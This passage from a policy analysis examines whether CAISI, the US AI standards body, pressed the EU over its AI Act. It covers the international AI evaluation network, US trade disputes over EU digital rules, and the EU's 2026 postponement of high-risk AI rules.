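CAISI regularly meets European officials in a network of government AI institutes. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first formal meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. At the time, NIST described the network as an effort to advance "the science of AI safety". Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

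The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. American dislike of the word "safety" probably contributed to the new name, though the British had already dropped the word.

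Members compare ways of testing AI models and write down what they agree on. In San Diego they agreed, among other things, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. They did not settle whether evaluators should always use a "risk model", a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists these points and does not mention any discussion of regulation.

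At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network presented its first best-practice guide, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and comparing results. The guide builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guidance on automated tests, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). So CAISI has influenced a body that includes the EU on testing methods, but not on what the law should require.

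CAISI treats the network as a place to promote American interests. NIST promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". It also wanted technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", wording that closely follows the AI Action Plan's passage on international governance.

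NIST named no foreign law in the announcement and paired the promise with support for sound measurement science, though the promise could be read as an indirect reference to the foreign-regulation clause. Its summary of what Lutnick had asked CAISI to do in June 2025 mentioned security guidelines and voluntary standards but not foreign regulation. If CAISI saw the network as a way to carry out the clause, an announcement about working with other governments was the natural place to mention it.

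The German Marshall Fund suggested the network as a forum where Europeans could work with the United States on AI safety. It probably would not have done so if CAISI were known for using the network's meetings to argue against the AI Act.

### Who has pressed the EU

Most of the public pressure has come from President Trump and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. They have complained mainly about the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, rather than the AI Act.

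In December 2025, Greer's office threatened to use "every tool" against European service companies if the EU did not stop "harassing" American tech firms, according to Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025). Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the companies named included the French AI developer Mistral. In April 2026, Greer told a House committee that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from the EU, South Korea and Australia (The Korea Times, 2026). He also confirmed that month that the US was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the European Commission, according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) from the technology think tank ITIF.

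The dispute escalated on July 23, when the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act. Greer said the same day that the EU's actions put transatlantic trade at risk, in a statement that does not mention the AI Act (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump announced a formal investigation of EU trade practices and predicted a "substantial" tariff (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). In November, *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) still described the investigation as one Trump had spoken about launching.

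By March 2026, Lutnick had also pressed European officials to reassess the EU's digital regulations, according to ITIF (2026). This is the clearest case of the Commerce Department doing what the clause describes, but the secretary did it rather than CAISI. ITIF also noted that a trade deal with South Korea included a promise not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy.

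Two disputes in the fall of 2026 were more directly about AI. The administration wanted to turn the State Department's Pax Silica initiative into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to its vague definitions, its use of the word "superintelligence" and the risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They evidently feared the pact could limit the laws they pass, but that is different from an American demand to change the AI Act.

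The other dispute was over a French proposal for the G7 countries to coordinate safety evaluations of advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Echikson and Bologa wrote that the Trump administration blocked the plan. CAISI would have been an obvious American participant, since it specializes in model evaluations and already does this kind of work with the British.

Reporters and analysts have attributed these moves to Trump, Greer, Lutnick or the administration in general, not to CAISI. CAISI's staff could still have helped privately, for example by briefing Lutnick before a meeting with European officials or telling a European counterpart that a testing requirement was unworkable. Neither would necessarily leave a public record. But there is no direct evidence of such private work, and it would be a supporting role.

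### Why the EU delayed parts of the AI Act

The EU softened the AI Act in 2026, which could look like a success for American pressure. On June 29, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval to amendments that postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

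The European Commission had at first refused requests from companies and several EU countries for a delay. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). By November, Regnier was more open to changes and cited concerns from industry and member states. When asked about American pressure, he said it was not for a third country to decide, according to Bloomberg's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025).

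The Commission's practical reason for proposing the delay was slow implementation by member states, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). It later said the new dates would help get technical standards, including the Act's harmonised standards, and other support in place before the rules applied, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

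The wider campaign to simplify EU law also began before Trump returned to office. The Council of the EU's press release on the amendments, *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to October 2024, when EU leaders called for action on two reports about Europe's economy. Mario Draghi, who wrote one of them, also suggested pausing the AI Act until the threats from AI were clearer, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*.

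But European officials had reason to play down any American influence. CEPA's *USTR bares its claws on Euro tech rules* noted that European leaders did not want to be seen bowing to outside pressure on their own laws. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application* named the US as one source of pressure on the Commission. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung reported "rumblings" of talks between the Trump administration and EU officials about amending the Act, and heavy lobbying by large tech companies. Some of this probably had an effect.

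But the amendments seem to reflect European interests more than American ones. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz personally lobbied to exempt AI in regulated industrial products and won support from France and Italy, Jordamøn reported. The final law exempts machinery from direct application of the Act, which German manufacturers had good reason to want. The EU kept its framework for scrutinizing the most powerful models, many of which come from American companies. It also banned AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent, and gave companies three extra months to mark AI-generated content instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

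So American pressure may have made a delay easier to agree on, but the EU had enough reasons of its own. There is no evidence that CAISI contributed to the delay.

### Washington's own turn to testing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed national security officials. By May, the White House was considering mandatory evaluations of the most advanced models before release, a kind of oversight the administration had often criticized. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs, according to Jordamøn.

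This made it harder to argue that European testing requirements were "unnecessary", though an administration can want to test American models itself and still object when foreign governments do so. Its stance abroad seems to have changed little. Trump's July threat over tech fines and the rejection of the French plan both came after the turn toward testing. In late November, the EU was still trying to win Trump over to a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

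EU and US policy has still converged somewhat. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, observed in August that the two sides were gradually moving closer on AI governance even as they trusted each other less. In September, Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy chief, also played down the regulatory gap, according to AFP's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules, says EU tech chief* (2026).

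Enforcement of foreign rules may be a harder test of CAISI's role. Uuk reported that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for details of recent safety incidents and how they had changed their safety practices in response. CAISI works with both companies and has its own guidance on handling such incidents, so it would be well placed to advise the US government on whether the Commission's questions are reasonable.
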